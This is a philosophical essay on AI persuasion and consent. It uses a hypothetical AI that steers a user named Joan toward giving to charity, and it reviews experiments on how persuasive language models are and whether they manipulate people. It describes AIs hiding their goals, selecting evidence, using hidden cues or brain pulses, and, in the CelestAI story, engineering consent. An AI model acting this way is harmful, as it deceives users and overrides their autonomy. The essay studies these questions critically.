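Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion. Bob presumably wants to decide on the basis of everything he would consider relevant, so he hasn't agreed to a discussion in which she leaves out some of the evidence. She also substitutes her judgement of what the facts show for his. Breakey adopts Tsai's point that in some decisions it matters both that the choice is right and that it is your own. Leaving out facts also has practical drawbacks. Bob may come across them later, give up a true belief and stop trusting Anna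 on other subjects. Anna never finds out whether he would have spotted a mistake in her view.

The fifth condition exempts much ordinary advocacy. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers expect a salesperson to praise the product. A persuader may also run out of time, though Breakey thinks this is no excuse in long or repeated discussions. It would hardly excuse an AI that talks to Joan for a month.

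Expectations are sometimes unclear. If your best friend sells cars, you may assume she will tell you about a model's faults because she is your friend, while she assumes you know her job is to sell the car. Joan could easily misread her AI in the same way. It has candidly helped her with her taxes, and she has no sign that it is now advocating for bed nets. If a malaria charity had offered her the same system as its fundraiser, she would have expected a one-sided case.

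Whether the selected evidence counts as rational manipulation depends on why the AI left out the weaker results. If it thought they would mislead her because the nets in those studies were old and torn, all five conditions could hold, provided we treat the company's reasons as the AI's own. But the fourth condition fails if the AI left them out only because it predicted that doing so would persuade her. That would be worse, because the company couldn't claim to have been protecting her from a mistake.

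Breakey accepts that teachers may leave evidence out when teaching children, whose claim to autonomy is weaker and who should eventually be able to judge for themselves whether their teachers chose well. He allows that doing so with adults may be justified in rare, urgent cases where a great deal is at stake. But he rejects the philosopher Stephen John's proposal that climate scientists should hide some of the messy workings of their field. John argues that the public has an idealised picture of science, so seeing these workings would wrongly reduce its confidence in true findings. Breakey objects that hiding them treats people's beliefs as instruments, even if the aim is to make those beliefs more accurate.

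The exception for urgent cases wouldn't cover Joan's AI, which had a month to show her the weaker results and explain why it didn't find them convincing.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A listener who expects one-sided evidence can allow for it, but the persuader may still have a lot of influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with an example from economic theory in which a prosecutor tries to convince a fully rational judge. Before any investigation, both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. (At exactly 0.5 she could go either way, and the example assumes that she convicts.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He has to report the result of his investigation honestly, but he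 can decide how to investigate, for instance by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to question.

Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With one that always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better by designing an investigation that always says "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and sometimes says it when he is innocent. If *q* is the probability of a "guilty" result for an innocent defendant, then by Bayes's rule the probability of guilt after such a result is

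0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This stays at 0.5 or above as long as 0.7*q* is no more than 0.3, so the highest *q* he can use is 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation gives a "guilty" result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent.

Her reasoning is correct. A "guilty" result raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, and an "innocent" result lowers it to 0. Bayes's rule requires only that these probabilities average to the original 0.3, and they do, since 60% of the cases end at 0.5 and 40% at 0. Yet the investigation hasn't helped her, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

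The prosecutor's success depends on knowing how much it takes to convince her. The highest conviction rate he can achieve is 0.3 divided by the probability of guilt she requires. If she required 0.9, he could get convictions in at most a third of cases, and he would get none if he instead used the investigation designed for 0.5. An AI with a detailed model of Joan would have a similar advantage, because it could estimate how strong a case she needs and how much it can leave out.

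Joan is worse placed than the judge in one respect, though, because she doesn't know how the AI chose its studies. In a later review of such models, Kamenica (2019) explains that they concern people who understand how the information was generated and respond to it rationally. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation always revealed the truth, the prosecutor could use one that always returned a guilty result, and the judge would convict all 100 defendants, 70 of them innocent. If the AI told Joan how it chose the studies, she could discount them as the judge does, but the judge's case suggests that the AI would still have considerable room to steer her.

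The exact figures don't carry over to Joan. A commenter on *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion in which an economist connects the model with persuasive AI, doubts that anyone could define all the possible states of the world for most real questions. The model also doesn't settle who has been wronged. It is hard to say that the prosecutor wrongs the judge, since she knows what he is doing and is no worse off than she would be without him. The 30 innocent people she convicts have a much stronger claim to have been wronged.

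### Would it have worked for a false conclusion?

The prosecutor's method is a poor guide to guilt because it also works on many innocent people. We can test any way of changing someone's mind by asking whether it would have worked equally well for a false conclusion. Brain stimulation fails this *truth-sensitivity test* because the pulses could just as easily have convinced Joan that bed nets spread malaria, and the hidden cue fails for the same reason. A mathematical proof passes because nobody can prove a false statement. The test therefore does better than asking whether an influence would still work if disclosed, which wrongly allowed brain stimulation, or whether knowing about it would let the person avoid its effect, which wrongly ruled out proofs.

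Sensitivity to truth comes in degrees. The prosecutor's investigation returns a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, so the result still gives the judge some evidence of guilt. If it returned "guilty" for every innocent defendant too, the result would be no evidence at all. Similarly, if an AI could convince Joan of anything, convincing her would be no evidence that it was right.

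The test has to apply to the AI's whole method, not just to its argument. If it applied only to the argument, every valid argument with true premises would pass, because such an argument can't have a false conclusion. But as McKenna points out, a language model will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on which you ask for. Two AIs could give Joan the same honest case for bed nets, word for word. The first would have made a case only if the evidence supported it, while the second would have argued just as convincingly for whatever its owner wanted her to believe. Only the first passes the test, and Joan can't tell from the conversation which one she is talking to.

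Passing the test isn't enough to make an influence acceptable. An AI that was never wrong could use the headset to instil only true beliefs, and its method would be perfectly sensitive to the truth, but Joan would still have had no chance to assess anything. Even if Alice argued only for choices that really were best for Bertha, it still wouldn't be Alice's place to do so.

The test has a deeper difficulty with values. It can deal with the factual claims Joan comes to accept, such as how many lives a given number of nets saves. But she also comes to think that she ought to give away a tenth of her income. To test the method that convinced her of this, we would have to know which moral conclusions are false, and people disagree about that. If moral claims are neither true nor false, the test doesn't apply to them at all.

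One substitute is to ask whether the AI could have brought Joan to the opposite view just as easily. If it could also have convinced her that she owes strangers nothing, then her new values depend more on what the AI wanted than on the reasons or her earlier values. This test captures much of what is troubling about an irresistible open argument, but it may be too strict. McKenna calls it a truism that most disputed questions have good arguments on more than one side. A gifted priest or philosophy tutor might therefore be able to lead a student either way on many moral questions, and we don't usually think this makes their teaching wrong. They can reduce the problem by setting out both sides, as the AI does when it gives Joan the best objections to its case, but they still decide how long to spend on each objection and which side gets the last word.

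### Who controls the arguments?

McKenna doesn't think people are irrational to let an AI persuade them. Someone who hears good arguments from a chatbot and changes her mind is responding to new evidence, and human sources lie and make mistakes too. He also doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people. He based that forecast on experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, but his main worry doesn't depend on the forecast.

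McKenna uses the term "marketplace of arguments" for the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people rely on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks to supply them. Ideally, this supply would include the central arguments on every side. Producing arguments used to take people time and effort, which limited how much of the supply anyone could provide. An AI can produce huge numbers of them within minutes, and only a few companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build the leading systems. McKenna compares these systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, whom people remember, perhaps unfairly, for arguing any side for a fee. The companies could use their systems to flood public debate with arguments and so decide which considerations most people hear. Even companies that meant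 well could distort debate this way.

A consent rule would do little about this, because each person's consent covers only what is done to that person. Suppose ten million people each agree, with full information, to discuss charity with the same AI. The AI is honest with all of them, but it always brings up malaria before prison reform. It has changed nobody's mind without permission, yet prison reform may slowly drop out of public discussion. Someone who refuses to talk to the AI is affected too, because the journalists she reads and the friends she argues with got their arguments from it, and they help elect the government she lives under.

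A remedy would have to apply to the supply of arguments as a whole. One option is to let companies use AI to persuade people only of true conclusions, or only with a fair balance of arguments. McKenna expects people to disagree about whether any given use meets these conditions. He imagines health officials who use AI to promote a new vaccine that needs more than 95% of people to take it. Anyone who thinks the vaccine does more harm than good will think the officials have broken the rule. A limit on how much of the supply one company may control wouldn't require anyone to decide who is right about vaccines. But it wouldn't make much difference to Joan, who would still spend most evenings talking to the same AI.

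## How persuasive are AI systems, and should strong influence require consent?

A well-read friend would probably not need Joan's permission to argue with her about bed nets. Many people would feel differently about an AI whose arguments nobody in her place could resist. Their reaction suggests a consent rule based on strength, which would require permission for any influence that is too hard to resist, whatever its route and however honest it is. Whether such a rule would apply to today's AI systems depends on how persuasive they are, which experimenters have begun to measure.

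### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 adults in the UK. Each participant chatted by text with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about 9 points. The researchers also compared chats with 200-word messages from the same model, for two of the models, and found the chats 41% and 52% more persuasive.

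Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. Developers' changes after this initial training made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they had a small, freely available model draft at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at a few large companies therefore wouldn't prevent others from using persuasive AI.

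Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values moved people less than either. But concentrating on facts made some models less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims accurate, but the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The models probably made more errors because they said more, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in such chats were inaccurate.

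Telling the models about the person they were talking to added only 0.4 points. This counts against the fear that a little personal data gives an AI great power over someone. We can infer less from it about Joan, whose AI has talked to her most evenings for a month. The models in these experiments knew only a participant's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as their age and party.

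### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. Participants chatted with either a person or an AI and were not told which. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

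Ordinary members of an online survey panel moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier chats. Afterwards they moved people by 9.7 points, still about 4 points less than the AI.

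The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per chat instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims in a chat had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

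In the fourth experiment, which resembles Joan's story, eighteen canvassers and an AI each tried to persuade participants to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

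The effects on political opinions faded too. Five to ten months after the chats, the AI's effect on the participants who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. So one chat has little effect after most of a year, but Joan's AI can return to the subject whenever her conviction weakens. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

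### Manipulation and labels

These experiments measured persuasion without separating manipulative tactics from good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to separate them in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, or chose between two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious food supplements. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards one option. For half of these participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

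The table shows how many people switched to the side the cards or the AI favoured, out of those who initially leaned the other way. The percentages are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts.

| Subject | Read cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI did much better than the cards on policy and finance, but instructing it to manipulate people made no significant difference there. With that instruction, 30.3% of its replies in the policy chats contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Some tactics may have backfired, since people changed their minds less often in chats with appeals to fear or guilt. They changed their minds more often when the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of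 information. These are only correlations, and they rely on an automated judge that often disagreed with human raters about borderline replies.

A ban on manipulative tactics would therefore leave much of the AI's measured influence in place. The remaining influence wasn't necessarily innocent, because the model hid its goal from everyone and argued only one side. This was closer to the selected evidence in Joan's story than to the open argument. None of the groups talked to an AI that stated its aim and presented the best objections to its position.

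Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not make it much less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised support by about a tenth of a point more than those without a label, and by about one point less than those credited to a human expert. Neither difference was significant, although older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

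The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a point or two, and other researchers have found larger ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. Neither result is much evidence about Stevens and Casey's "due notice", because a label naming an AI as the author, which would also be accurate on Joan's recipes, doesn't show a reader that somebody is trying to change her mind.

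### What an average shift leaves open

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 52 points and nobody else moved. Neither pattern would show that the AI was irresistible. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. That is a striking result for a 15-minute conversation, but slightly more than half of them still didn't support the position.

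Someone who changed her mind may have been able to resist the AI but seen no reason to, because she found its case convincing. To know how resistible the AI was, we would need to know what would have happened if she had tried. None of these experiments asked people to resist, gave them time to look for counterarguments or offered them an adviser to argue the other side.

None of these studies tried to change a person's deeper values. Changing someone's rating of a transport policy by 13 points is much less than changing what she lives for. Other research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite has found that chatbots can shift moral opinions, voting preferences and belief in conspiracy theories. Those effects matter, but they don't show that an AI can replace most of a person's commitments. A direct test is unlikely for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues chose low stakes because they could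 not defend doing real harm to their participants. The participants in all these studies had agreed to take part in research, unlike the Reddit users on whom University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI-written comments.

The evidence shows that current AI systems can out-argue the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit, at least in short text conversations with strangers. The experiments can't settle whether influence that strong needs consent. They also don't show whether anyone can build the AI Armstrong imagines, which overwhelms people in ten minutes.

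### Faden and Beauchamp's scale

The best-known attempt to rank influences by strength comes from a work of medical ethics, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which orders them by how much they control the person. Coercion, at one end, is always controlling because it uses a credible threat of harm so severe that the person can't resist acting to avoid it. Persuasion, at the other end, is never controlling because it appeals to reason and the person accepts the view freely. Manipulation covers the range in between and includes changing a person's options, distorting her information and playing on her psychology.

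Within that range, autonomy depends on how easily the particular person can resist the influence. A £50 payment for joining a drug trial might hardly tempt a well-paid dentist, but someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday may find it almost impossible to refuse. On Faden and Beauchamp's view, a patient can still decide autonomously under manipulation if she can resist it without much difficulty.

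Faden and Beauchamp use the scale to decide whether a patient's agreement to treatment is voluntary. A *resistibility threshold* applies the same idea to whether an influence needs consent at all. It would require consent for any influence that the person could not reasonably be expected to resist.

There is a good argument for requiring consent when an influence is too strong to resist. If Joan can resist an influence while it is happening, she can refuse it at any point, so she loses little if nobody asked her beforehand. If she can't resist it once it has begun, asking for her consent beforehand gives her the only useful chance to refuse. This also explains why people ask more of a surgeon than of a campaigner, without assuming that it matters whether something touches the brain.

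In the four versions of Joan's story, the threshold requires consent for the hidden cue and the brain stimulation if both are as powerful as described. It also requires consent for the selected evidence if she had no realistic way to discover what the AI left out, and for the open argument if nobody in her place could have resisted it. Covering the irresistible argument is an advantage over a rule against bypassing reason, which would allow it. But here the threshold departs from Faden and Beauchamp, who don't count persuasion by reasons as controlling, however compelling the reasons are.

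It is also hard to say what resisting an argument would involve. A sensible test is whether the listener could have stopped to think, looked for a flaw, consulted somebody else or left. By that test, an AI that gives her 300 words within a second is harder to resist than one that makes the same case over a week with links to its sources, even if both convince her. It would make less sense to ask whether she could refuse by sheer will to believe what the evidence seems to show, because hardly anyone could resist even an ordinary argument that way.

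### Is brainwashing wrong because it works?

The threshold is based on the assumption that people object to extreme cases such as brainwashing because the influence is so strong. Participants in an online discussion of persuasive AI disagreed about this. One said that people distinguish methods of persuasion by how well they work: a quiet, rational twenty-minute chat is fine, raving to a large mob is dubious because of the way crowds behave, and keeping someone awake for twenty days and nights while repeating the same message is brainwashing.

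Another participant asked whether people object to brainwashing only because it is effective, and they clearly have other reasons. Keeping a prisoner awake for twenty days is cruel, and it is wrong even if his beliefs don't change. A large change in someone's values also doesn't always show that anyone wronged her. The first participant gave universities as an example. Some conservative parents panic about what university will do to their children, and the participant thought the change in values worried them more than the content or the methods. Yet most people don't think universities brainwash students, even if many students leave with different politics.

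The difference between university and brainwashing has little to do with how much a person changes. Students usually choose to go, knowing that university may change them. They hear from lecturers who disagree with one another, and they can argue back or drop out. The same is true of some people who join a monastery and come to see the world differently. If Joan had signed up for a long course on what people owe to strangers, and her values had changed as much as they do in the story, few people would think her teachers had wronged her.

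Strong influence can still be a warning sign. Somebody argued in the same discussion that an AI that can convince anyone of anything is unlikely to track the truth, so it would fail the truth-sensitivity test. A university that could make every student believe whatever its chancellor wanted would have the same fault. This objection applies to influence that is strong whatever it is used for, but not to influence that is strong only when the evidence is strong.

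### A proof and a pulse

Mathematical proofs are an innocent kind of influence that is hard to resist. Someone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers can't go on believing that there is a largest one. If every influence that is too hard to resist needed consent, maths teachers would have to ask their students' permission before each proof.

A proof can change something important to the listener, though a defender of the threshold might reply that this is rare. In June 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege with a short argument that Frege's system contained a contradiction. Frege had spent much of his career on that system, and the second volume setting it out was already at the printer's. He saw at once that he had no good answer. Russell hadn't asked whether Frege wanted to know, but it would be strange to say that Russell had wronged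 him.

It is acceptable for a maths teacher to change pupils' minds with a proof mainly because they can check the reasoning. If a step were wrong, they could find the mistake and reject the conclusion. The pupils may not have invited this, since they may be in the room only because the law requires it. Frege had invited criticism by publishing his system. That may well be part of why it was acceptable to change his mind, and it is a reason to be more careful with someone who has invited nothing.

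The opposite problem arises when an influence is easy to resist. Suppose the AI uses Joan's headset to add a very weak pulse, which gives her a passing inclination to donate, no stronger than the one she feels when she walks past a collector with a tin. She can ignore it without effort, and often does. Under the threshold, the AI needs no permission, but most people would think it should have asked.

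Part of the explanation is that the AI is misusing a headset she wears for her migraines. The effect on her mind adds to the complaint only if the intuition behind Douglas's case of the sleeping housemate is right. If lightening the housemate's dreams is wrong in itself, even a slight change to someone's mind can require consent. Someone who doesn't share that faint intuition can attribute the whole complaint to the misuse of the headset.

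A lie that Joan could easily have checked raises a similar difficulty without any device. If the AI tells her that a net costs 50p when a quick search would show that it costs several times as much, she could have resisted the influence, but the AI has still wronged her. Whether Joan's donation was her own choice is a separate question from whether the AI treated her properly. Faden and Beauchamp's scale can therefore allow for this case, while the threshold treats the two questions as one.

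### Combining strength with reasons

The proof and the pulse show that a rule can't be based on strength alone. One response is to require consent only when an influence is both hard to resist and independent of good reasons. This rule would require consent for the hidden cue and the full brain stimulation, but not for the proof or the weak pulse. It would also allow an open argument, however irresistible, if its reasons are good. Requiring consent when an influence has *either* feature would cover the pulse, but it would also cover teaching maths and placing salad at eye level.

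A sliding scale works better. The less an influence depends on good reasons, the weaker it must be to be allowed without consent. There is no limit on how persuasive a proof may be. A fundraiser's film that moves people partly by showing a child's face may have some effect, but it shouldn't overwhelm them. A pulse from a headset, which offers no reasons at all, would need consent unless its effect were trivial. If the effect is trivial, like making the hairs on someone's arm quiver, the remaining objection is to the misuse of the headset.

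To place an AI's arguments on this scale, we have to know how much of their strength comes from good reasons. The experiments give some reason to suspect that not all of it does. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same effect on participants, who could not tell them apart. The AI's advantage also disappeared when the same AI, with the same instructions, had to write briefly and slowly.

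The participants may still have been rational. Someone who hears 37 apparent facts in favour of a policy has more reason to support it than someone who hears 12, if she has no grounds to doubt any of them. A longer list is also more likely to include an argument that addresses her own doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations from a third, that people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. But she can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so even if her reasoning is sound, she depends on whoever decided what the AI would tell her.

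### The gap in ability

That dependence suggests another condition, which concerns the two parties as well as the influence. Perhaps an AI needs consent because its knowledge and speed far exceed the listener's ability to respond. People already expect more of doctors and financial advisers than of friends, partly because patients and clients can't check most of what they are told. This could explain why Joan's friend may argue with her freely while the AI may not, even if both use the same words.

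A gap in ability can't by itself make consent necessary. A maths teacher knows far more than her pupils, but she doesn't need their permission to show them a proof. World champion debaters can out-argue most strangers. If they may try to change a stranger's mind about transport policy without asking, it isn't obvious that an AI must ask because it moves people by another 4 or 5 points. A defender of requiring consent could say that the debaters should ask too, but that would change ordinary life a lot and put a special burden on people for being good at explaining what they think.

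The gap matters more when the stronger party can use it to keep the weaker one from judging the reasons. A teacher who knows more than her pupils can use that advantage to help them check her, by writing each step on the board and waiting until they have followed it. An AI could do the same for Joan by pointing out which of its claims are disputed and where she might find the best reply. But if it uses its speed to stay ahead of her questions, or its knowledge of her to avoid facts that would make her hesitate, the gap becomes a reason to ask her permission first.

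There may also be ways to reduce the gap without asking for consent. The company could limit how much its AI says at once, or give Joan a second AI to find faults in the first one's case. Limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasiveness to that of the coached debaters. It would still be more persuasive than almost anyone Joan is likely to meet, but she would have time to think between messages and far fewer claims to check. None of this would help her with the headset, because a pulse contains no claims for her to check or a second AI to answer.

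## Is consent valid when the AI has shaped the person who gives it?

Suppose the company that runs Joan's AI adopts the narrow reading of the consent rule. The AI may not use her headset to change her values unless she agrees, but it may say anything to get her agreement. After a month of evening conversations, it offers her a course of pulses that would make her care about children with malaria as much as she does about her own nieces. She says yes. The company has followed its rule, but its AI spent that month shaping the person who gave permission.

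### An AI that always asks

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about CelestAI, an AI that follows a rule of this kind. Her methods prompted two forum readers to debate arguments and hummed tunes. A games company builds her to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", and she does so by moving their minds into a virtual world where they live as ponies. The move destroys their human bodies.

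According to TV Tropes' fan-written summary of *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI needs a person's verbal or written consent before she moves or alters his mind. The consent doesn't have to be informed; the right words count even if he doesn't understand them or is in no state to decide. She also may not coerce anyone into moving, but her programming defines coercion so narrowly that she can arrange events until people want to go.

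Lars, who has grown rich from the game, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at one of her centres and agrees to move. The summary suggests that she had put a large amount of alcohol into his blood. His first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that she could have altered his brain to make him enjoy it, but that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the alteration, and as she stares at him, he realises that she did.

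Lars's first agreement is invalid because he was drunk. His second is harder to fault, since he is sober, knows what the alteration will do and has a good reason to want it. But CelestAI arranged the misery that gives him that reason. If a roofer secretly loosens your tiles and then offers to mend them, he can't treat your acceptance as he could if a storm had done the damage, because he already owed you the repair. CelestAI likewise owed Lars a way out of his misery that didn't require letting her alter him.

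*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the website that hosts the story, objects that no existing AI resembles CelestAI, because nobody has built a system that maximises a goal like hers. But the loophole in her rule doesn't depend on how she works. If a company rewards any capable system for getting people to say yes, and checks only whether they said it, the system has an incentive to use any method that works.

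### Lies, manipulation and skill

A lie can invalidate a person's agreement. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that this happens when the lie conceals a *deal-breaker*, a feature that would make the person unwilling to go ahead if she knew about it. Suppose the AI tells Joan that the effect of the pulses will wear off after a year, when it is actually permanent. If she would not accept a permanent change, she hasn't consented to the change she gets. If she would have accepted one, the AI still has her consent despite the lie.

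Some people find this standard too strict. They think a lie cancels consent only if it is about the nature of the act, such as calling an operation a massage, and that lying about where the surgeon trained is a lesser wrong. The strict standard is more attractive when someone wants to alter a person's values, because there is no agreement on which features of such a change are central. One person may care most about whether it is permanent, and another about whether it will turn her against her church.

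An AI can also get past a deal-breaker without hiding it. It could spend three weeks persuading Joan that permanence doesn't matter, then describe the pulses honestly and ask for her consent. Permanence is no longer a deal-breaker by then, so we find nothing wrong if we look only at what she is willing to accept when she agrees. Perhaps nothing is wrong if the AI gave her good arguments. But if it used a hidden cue, her willingness comes from an influence she never agreed to.

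Maximilian Kiener's *When Do Nudges Undermine Voluntary Consent?* (2021) argues that a nudge undermines a patient's voluntary consent if and only if nobody could justify it to that patient. For example, a surgeon might say that 90 patients in 100 survive an operation rather than that 10 die. He could justify this wording to a patient who is too terrified of the word "die" to think about anything else, but hardly on the grounds that his clinic needed the fee.

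The company couldn't justify the hidden cue to Joan by telling her that she would otherwise have said no. But it might succeed if it waited to explain itself until the cue had made her devoted to the cause. The test is therefore useful here only if it requires the company to be able to justify the influence to Joan as she was before it began.

Skill in persuasion doesn't by itself make consent invalid. If it did, doctors would have a reason to explain things badly. A surgeon who finds the right comparison for each patient will get more of them to agree than a colleague who explains things unclearly, but his patients have probably also understood more.

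An AI's skill at persuasion does weaken consent as evidence that a proposal suits the person who accepts it. Consent normally provides some evidence of this, as well as permission, because people turn down many things that don't suit them. Suppose 100 users read a neutral description of the pulses and 20 accept them. The AI then talks to another 100 similar users and 95 accept. About 75 of those 95 would have refused after reading the neutral description. Some might have refused for bad reasons, so the AI may have helped them. But if it could get 95 out of 100 users to accept almost anything, the company can't cite their acceptance as a sign that the pulses are good for people. Each of the 95 may still have given valid permission, if the AI was honest and left them able to judge.

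Influence that is hard to resist can support a person's autonomy. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine Alex, a student with epilepsy whose implant gives him a strong urge to rest when a long study session threatens to cause a seizure. The urge is hard to resist, but it serves his own aim of staying well, and having fewer seizures leaves him freer to live as he wants. They conclude that the difficulty of resisting an influence is an imperfect sign of lost autonomy. But Alex had his aim before the implant gave him any urges, whereas Joan's AI would supply both the aim and the urge.

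### Agreeing to hear an argument

If some arguments need permission, the AI will have to ask before making them. Informed consent is awkward here because fully disclosing an argument means presenting it. A surgeon can describe an incision without making it, but an AI that asks, "May I point out that you would hardly miss £333 a month?" has already pointed it out. The AI can avoid this only by telling Joan something less than the full argument, such as its topic, aim, method or likely effect.

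Joan knows too little if she knows only the topic. If she agrees to talk about charity, she may expect to discuss whether to keep some coins ready for the next collector, not whether to give away a tenth of her income for life.

The aim is more informative because she learns from it how her life might change. If she hears "I'd like to convince you to give away a tenth of what you earn", she can refuse or listen warily. With some subjects, though, stating the aim reveals nearly everything. A friend who asks whether he may try to convince you that your husband is having an affair has already told you most of what you could have refused to hear.

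The AI can describe its method without using it. It can tell Joan whether it will give both sides, draw on what it knows about her, and use anything besides argument. Telling her beforehand matters most for influences like the hidden cue, which she can't assess once they start. The AI could also report the likely effect, as the leaflet in a box of pills does. Based on Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a company could already warn people that nearly half of those who opposed a policy came to support it after one chat.

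If Joan knows the aim, the method and the likely effect, she knows roughly what a patient knows before exploratory surgery. She still can't judge whether the reasons are worth hearing, because she hasn't heard them. She accepts a risk of changing her mind for reasons someone else has chosen, and people can validly accept risks.

Nobody could hold a conversation with an AI that repeated all this before each sentence. Kiener and Douglas draw a helpful distinction between *type transparency*, where a person knows in general what a device does, and *token transparency*, where she also knows each time it acts. In one of their examples, Maya, a scientist with epilepsy, has an implant that warns her before every seizure, and the warnings make her so anxious that they disable her nearly as much as the seizures do. After long discussions with her medical team, she switches the implant to a mode that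 prevents seizures silently. Kiener and Douglas think that giving up token transparency increases her autonomy.

In the same way, someone who has chosen a diet could let an AI steer her towards it without announcing each attempt. Joan would take a greater risk if she agreed to let the AI occasionally argue for good causes in their conversations without telling her. Unlike Maya, who doesn't need to assess each pulse, Joan needs to assess each argument, and she is less likely to do so if she doesn't know that one has started. Kiener and Douglas also allow doctors to delay some disclosures if they commit to making them later. If an AI delayed explaining its methods of persuasion, the person would hear the explanation after the methods had already worked on her.

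### Approval after the fact

Being content with a change afterwards can't count as permission for it, because permission has to come before the act. A company might still prefer to rely on how people feel afterwards instead of asking first. Joan is content with her new conviction however she came by it, and Lars presumably enjoys being a pony once CelestAI has altered him. Joan can at most forgive the company, although her approval might still be evidence that the change was good for her.

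How good the evidence is depends on how likely she would be to approve of a change that was bad for her. Take a career change that is as likely as not to suit the person who makes it. Suppose that 90% of the people it suits are glad a year later, and so are 30% of the people it doesn't suit. If someone says she is glad, the probability that the change suited her is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

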